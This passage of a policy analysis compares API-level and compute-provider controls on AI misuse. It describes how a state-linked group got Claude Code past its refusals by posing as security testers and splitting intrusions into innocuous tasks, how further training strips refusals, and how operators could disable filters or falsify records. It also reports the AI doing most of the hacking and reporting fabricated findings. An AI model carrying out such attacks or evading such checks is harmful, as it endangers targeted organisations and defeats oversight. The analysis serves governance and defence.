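The operator can also set a different limit for each customer. Anthropic allowed accounts in its lowest tier 50 requests and 30,000 prompt tokens a minute, and accounts in its highest numbered tier 4,000 requests and up to 10 million prompt tokens. An attacker who needed 120 requests a minute would have to open three accounts in the lowest tier. The limit is only a nuisance unless the operator notices that one person controls all three.

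Filters vary more between companies than limits do. Amazon sells a filter that its customers configure, while Anthropic runs its own filter on its servers. OpenAI offers a free filter that a customer's software can call before or after the model answers. Google lets customers adjust the thresholds for four categories, such as hate speech, and adds fixed filters for child sexual abuse material and personal data. If a law required "output filtering" without defining it, one company could comply with a check that no customer can avoid, and another with a tool that customers may choose not to use.

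All of this depends on the operator being willing to monitor how customers use the system. OpenAI normally keeps abuse-monitoring records for 30 days, but it can agree to leave a customer's content out of them or to store nothing. It can still filter that customer's requests as they arrive, but its investigators will have no text to review if something goes wrong.

### What only a supplier of hardware can do

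Heim and colleagues compare compute providers with airlines, which have to check passengers' identities, keep records and sometimes refuse boarding. But an airline does not know what its passengers will do when they arrive, and a compute provider probably won't know what its customers do with the computing power.

A compute provider can act where an API operator cannot or will not. It can switch off rented machines running an open-weight model, even if someone has modified the model. It can also check an operator's claims against records the operator did not write.

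Suppose a company tells a regulator that it runs only DeepSeek's R1 model and processes 2 billion tokens a day. Its compute provider's records show 2,000 H100s, all busy with inference. In the slower of the two configurations described earlier, SemiAnalysis measured 74.2 tokens a second for each chip, so the declared work would need about

2 × 10^9 ÷ (74.2 × 86,400) ≈ 312 chips.

That leaves nearly 1,700 chips for the company to explain. It might be running its machines very inefficiently or running a second model it has not declared. The discrepancy gives the regulator a reason to inspect, though it does not prove anything. The company's own API records would not have revealed a second model, because a company that hides a model can also leave it out of its records.

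A compute provider can also put pressure on an operator that breaks the rules openly. If the law required an operator to block certain answers and it switched off its filter to keep customers, a regulator could find out by opening an ordinary account and sending test prompts. If the operator then ignored an order to restore the filter, the regulator could order its compute provider to withdraw the machines. This power would be more useful as a threat than in practice, because using it would also cut off every honest customer.

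### The two layers compared

The table applies this comparison to the four arrangements introduced at the start: a developer's own API (A), a cloud company that hosts a developer's model (B), open weights on rented machines (C), and weights on hardware the operator owns (D).

| Arrangement and layer | Person or firm identified | Information available | Narrowest action | Can it stop a harmful user? | Can it stop the operator? | Can it stop altered weights? | Cost to privacy |
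|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** Developer's API | Account holder | Prompts and answers | Block one answer | Yes | No, the operator controls it | Yes, on the developer's own servers | High |
| **A.** Outside firm renting machines to the developer | The developer | Chips, hours, power, network traffic | Withdraw some of the developer's machines | Only by stopping other users too | Yes, given evidence from elsewhere | Only by stopping other models too | Low |
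| **B.** Cloud company's API and hardware | Cloud customer | Prompts, answers and hardware data | Block one answer | Yes | No, the company would be checking itself | Yes, on the company's own servers | High |
| **C and D.** Operator's own API | Anyone the operator chooses to register | Prompts and answers | Block one answer | Only if the operator wants to | No | No | High if the operator keeps the text |
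| **C.** Compute provider | Account holder | Chips, hours, power, network traffic | Stop one account, sometimes one server | Only by stopping other users too | Yes, given evidence from elsewhere | Yes | Low with coarse readings |
| **D.** Controls built into chips | Registered owner, if there is a register | Location or amount of use | Stop one chip | Only by stopping other users too | Only if the operator cannot disable them | Yes, if they stop all work on the chip | Low with coarse readings |

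The entries on altered weights depend on where a safeguard is. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but Ansari cites work by Qi and colleagues showing that further training can remove these refusals. Rules in the software that runs an agent, such as a list of permitted actions, still work unless the person who altered the model also controls that software. A separate filter or an account suspension still works unless that person controls the whole platform. A customer who retrains a model on the developer's servers still has to get past the developer's filters, while someone who has downloaded the weights can discard every safeguard.

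### An espionage campaign run through Claude

API monitoring eventually exposed a campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to break into computers. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

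People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, such as finding weaknesses, writing code to exploit them, trying stolen passwords and sorting the data it took. It also made things up, sometimes reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery, so the group had to check its results.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The group claimed to be employees of security firms testing their clients' defences, and split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. A filter that judged one prompt at a time would have flagged little. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At the attack's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, far faster than a person could. Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic worked out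 the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and shared information with the authorities.

A firm supplying the chips would almost certainly have missed all this, and probably the attack on Hugging Face too. Large AI services process many customers' requests together on the same chips, so the group's requests were probably mixed with those of ordinary programmers.

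The episode is weaker evidence for API controls than it first appears. The only account comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its safeguards work. Those safeguards did not prevent the successful break-ins. Anthropic also says it could observe only the group's use of Claude. A banned group can move to another company's model or to an open one without Anthropic knowing.

Anthropic now seems to track many such groups. Under Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026, a catalogue of security research at the German institute Fraunhofer FKIE lists 37 codes like the one Anthropic gave this group.

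### Google Cloud and the most capable outside models

An attack split into harmless-looking tasks can be detected only by putting the tasks back together, which requires stored text. Google now stores all of this text for the most capable outside models on its cloud. It runs both the accelerators and the API through which customers reach these models (arrangement B).

For its own ordinary models, Google saves a customer's prompts only if an automated check finds something suspicious, and large customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* sets stricter terms for models the company designates "Advanced AI". Under these terms, Google may keep every prompt and answer for up to 30 days, outside the customer's account, and authorised staff may read them where necessary. Customers must accept the terms before using the models, unless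 Google agrees otherwise in writing. An earlier version allowed Google to keep the text for 60 days.

By late November 2026, Google was applying the addendum to every version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, and to OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. It covered recent versions of Claude Opus and Sonnet only when customers used them within Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Some customers can be exempt from the addendum if the model's developer approves them for a service that retains no data.

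Customers who use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Google's cloud must let Google share their text with Anthropic. Both companies can then look for misuse, and Anthropic, unlike Google, can compare activity on Google's cloud with activity on its own API. But a hospital that sends patients' records to one of these models has to trust both companies with them. It also can't use its own encryption keys to protect the copies stored in Google's abuse logs.

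Power readings from the hardware add little to what Google knows about these customers, since they reveal far less than prompts do. They would be more useful to someone checking Google, but the addendum gives nobody that role. Google's terms are also milder for its own frontier model. For the version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser limits on cybersecurity work, the logs stay inside the customer's environment, and customers with a master agreement are exempt from human review by default. The difference may have an innocent explanation, since Anthropic itself insisted on the data sharing. Even so, Google cannot take the place of an outside inspector while it sets the monitoring rules for both its own models and its competitors'.

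Ansari concludes that cloud platforms in this position have more controls available than anyone else. Of the 20 mechanisms in the study, ten could serve as a platform's main tools, compared with seven for a national regulator, five for a group of governments acting together and one for an industry regulating itself. All ten become ineffective when the model runs somewhere else.

### Russian propaganda and criminal chatbots on open weights

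The security-intelligence company Recorded Future (2024) identified a network of fake news sites aimed at the United States, Britain and France. It called the network CopyCop and suspected that it operated from Russia. CopyCop used language models to copy and translate articles from real newspapers and rewrite them with a political slant. A year later, Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* reported new evidence that the network was running its own uncensored models, based on Meta's Llama 3, instead of relying on Western AI companies.

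Meta cannot suspend a user of these models. If CopyCop rents its accelerators, the compute provider could close the account once somebody had traced the articles to that account. Tracing them would be difficult, because readers see only a website, and the server that publishes an article may not be the one that generated it. If the machines are in Russia, Western authorities would also need a Russian company to cooperate.

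The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025* describes criminal hacking chatbots, some built on a developer's API and others on an open model that criminals can host themselves. The first group used Grok through xAI's API. Security researcher Simonovich told The Record that xAI could in theory recognise the instructions these tools sent to Grok and revoke their API keys, although the makers would probably try again. The second group used Mixtral, which criminals can offer to customers through an API of their own. Such a service may well have accounts, limits and payment checks, but the criminals run them.

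Even an honest owner can lose control of who uses a model. Ollama, a program for running open models, normally accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on. According to SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. If strangers then used the model to write malicious code, the compute provider's identity check would lead investigators to a careless owner instead of the culprits.

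Many altered models will run on people's own computers, with no compute provider involved. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj studied open models that had been modified to comply with requests the originals refuse. More than half came in a format designed for consumer hardware, and versions with 14 billion parameters sometimes complied as readily as versions with 70 billion. The top 5% of publishers accounted for over 60% of downloads, so the websites that distribute models could make altered versions harder to find by removing a small number of publishers. This control belongs to neither the computing power layer nor the API layer, and it would not affect copies that people already have.

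### Twenty mechanisms against twelve kinds of adversary

Ansari's study is the most systematic attempt to rate such controls against different opponents. Its 20 mechanisms fall into monitoring, verification (checking that the monitoring data are true) and enforcement. Fifteen have a commercial basis, including all seven enforcement mechanisms. Two more need two or three years of engineering: classifying requests by which parts of a model they activate, and offering attestation through the API. Another two need perhaps five to ten years of research, because they would attach to each answer a proof that a particular model had produced it. Ansari describes the last mechanism as speculative. It would measure each request's energy use for oversight.

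Ansari then considered adversaries in four roles: the developer of the model, the operator that serves it, the user, and someone who retrains it or builds an agent around it. Each can have low, medium or high resources, which gives twelve kinds of adversary. Ansari rated every mechanism against each kind as adequate, partial, inadequate or not applicable. These are the numbers of mechanisms rated adequate against users and operators.

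| Adversary's resources | Adequate against a user | Adequate against an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Medium | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| High, such as a state | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Users are less able than operators to evade controls because their requests must pass through somebody else's system. An operator with its own hardware can switch off the filters, ignore the limits and write false records. Attestation and cryptographic signatures on an agent's tool use are the only two mechanisms that remain adequate against an operator with medium resources. Both rely on keys that the operator does not hold.

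Ansari rates 17 mechanisms inadequate against an operator with a state's resources and three, attestation, signatures and rate limits, partial. "Partial" seems generous for rate limits. Ansari reasons that a state would still have to use a commercial platform to reach commercial scale, but a state with its own accelerators and an open model doesn't need one.

The ratings deserve only moderate confidence. The study is a preprint by one author. A second person independently rated the readiness of seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreeing on five and differing by one step on two. The agreement score is 0.74 if near misses count as partial agreement and 0.53 if they don't, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. No second person rated the mechanisms against the twelve adversaries, and the most important conclusions depend on those ratings.

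Some of the ratings also look inconsistent. Ansari rates attestation adequate against an operator with medium resources but not against one with low resources, although anything that stops the stronger operator should stop the weaker one. Ansari also rates reports of a model's test results adequate against someone who retrains the model, while admitting that this person could refuse to run the tests or submit a different model. In checking the companies' documents, Ansari searched for keywords instead of reading them in full, and Amazon's guide alone is about 4,800 pages long. Different ratings might change the exact counts, but they probably wouldn't change the broad pattern that controls weaken as the operator becomes more capable and less honest, because that pattern follows from who controls the system.

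To deal with dishonest operators, Ansari suggests borrowing from drug safety. American and European regulators collect reports of side effects through their own systems, so a manufacturer that hides a problem does not control all the evidence. A similar system for deployed AI would give regulators some of the information about harm that compute providers lack.

### When hardware and inference controls can replace each other

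Ansari also compared the 20 inference mechanisms with the 20 hardware mechanisms from the earlier study. Nine of the inference mechanisms have a close hardware equivalent. For example, counting a customer's tokens corresponds to keeping cloud billing records, and suspending a deployment corresponds to an off-switch in the chip. Three others depend on evidence from hardware. For instance, a company's promise to run a model only in Europe is only as reliable as the evidence of where its chips are.

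The remaining eight methods have no hardware substitute. They include filtering answers, reading a model's reasoning and restricting an agent's actions. Another of the eight is a mathematical proof of which model produced an answer. It has a counterpart for training, but the two work so differently that a regulator would need both.

According to Ansari's "conditional substitution principle", a government can apply the nine close equivalents either when developers train models or when people use them, and get comparable coverage, if two conditions are met. The activity the government wants to control must take place mainly at the stage it has chosen, and people must have only a limited ability to replace training with inference, or inference with training.

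Suppose a government wants to know who has an AI system that can find serious software flaws. If only a very large training run can produce one, identity checks on companies that rent large clusters will identify whoever builds it. But the checks will miss someone who gets the same results by letting a smaller model try thousands of times, because that person never rents a large cluster. Checking only API customers can miss someone who retrains an open model until it finds flaws in a few attempts and then runs it privately.

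Ansari argues that when the conditions fail, the three mechanisms that depend on hardware evidence become more important, because training and inference both need chips. The second condition already looks doubtful for hacking, because extra inference helped so much in the Lyptus tests described earlier.

The principle is an untested argument, and Ansari does not say how similar two controls must be to count as "comparable". Some of the equivalents are loose. For example, Ansari pairs limiting a user's requests with slowing down chips, but slowing a company's chips affects all its users. The principle is therefore more helpful for deciding whether rules on training need support from rules on use than for deciding whether a compute provider could do an API operator's job.

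### Which layer deserves effort first?

One argument for starting with the API is that new dangers appear first in the most capable models, which are still closed and which most people can reach only through an API. A company that discovers a new kind of misuse can change its filter or suspend an account the same day, whereas controls built into chips would take years to reach enough machines. API controls also avoid burdening innocent customers, and most already exist, so a government could begin by requiring companies to keep adequate records and apply their filters consistently.

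API controls are also available to more countries. Ansari cites research by Lehdonvirta and colleagues that divides the world into a "Compute North", whose data centres let it govern training, and a "Compute South", which can mostly govern only how people use models.

One argument for putting effort into computing power is that AI companies already have commercial reasons to build API controls. They need accounts and token counts to bill customers, and they don't want to become known as the supplier spies prefer. Public money and political attention may therefore change less there than at compute providers, which have little commercial reason to compare customer lists with rival providers or keep hardware records for a regulator. Most of the mechanisms still missing are for verifying an operator's claims. Ansari considers attestation through the API the cheapest next step, because cloud companies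 already sell the necessary hardware and would only have to connect it to their AI services.

Compute providers also have reason to prepare early. If an open model matches a closed one within seven months, the closed model's filters can keep a dangerous ability out of general circulation for only that long. After that, a compute provider may be the only company still able to cut off a harmful operator, and it will need identity checks, records and emergency contacts in place by then. This argument doesn't apply to models that run on a gaming card.

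A regulator could begin overseeing both layers at modest cost by requiring large API operators to report how many tokens they process with each model, and requiring their compute providers to confirm how many chips each operator uses. Neither report would contain anyone's prompts. Operators that own their data centres would have to let an inspector count the chips instead.
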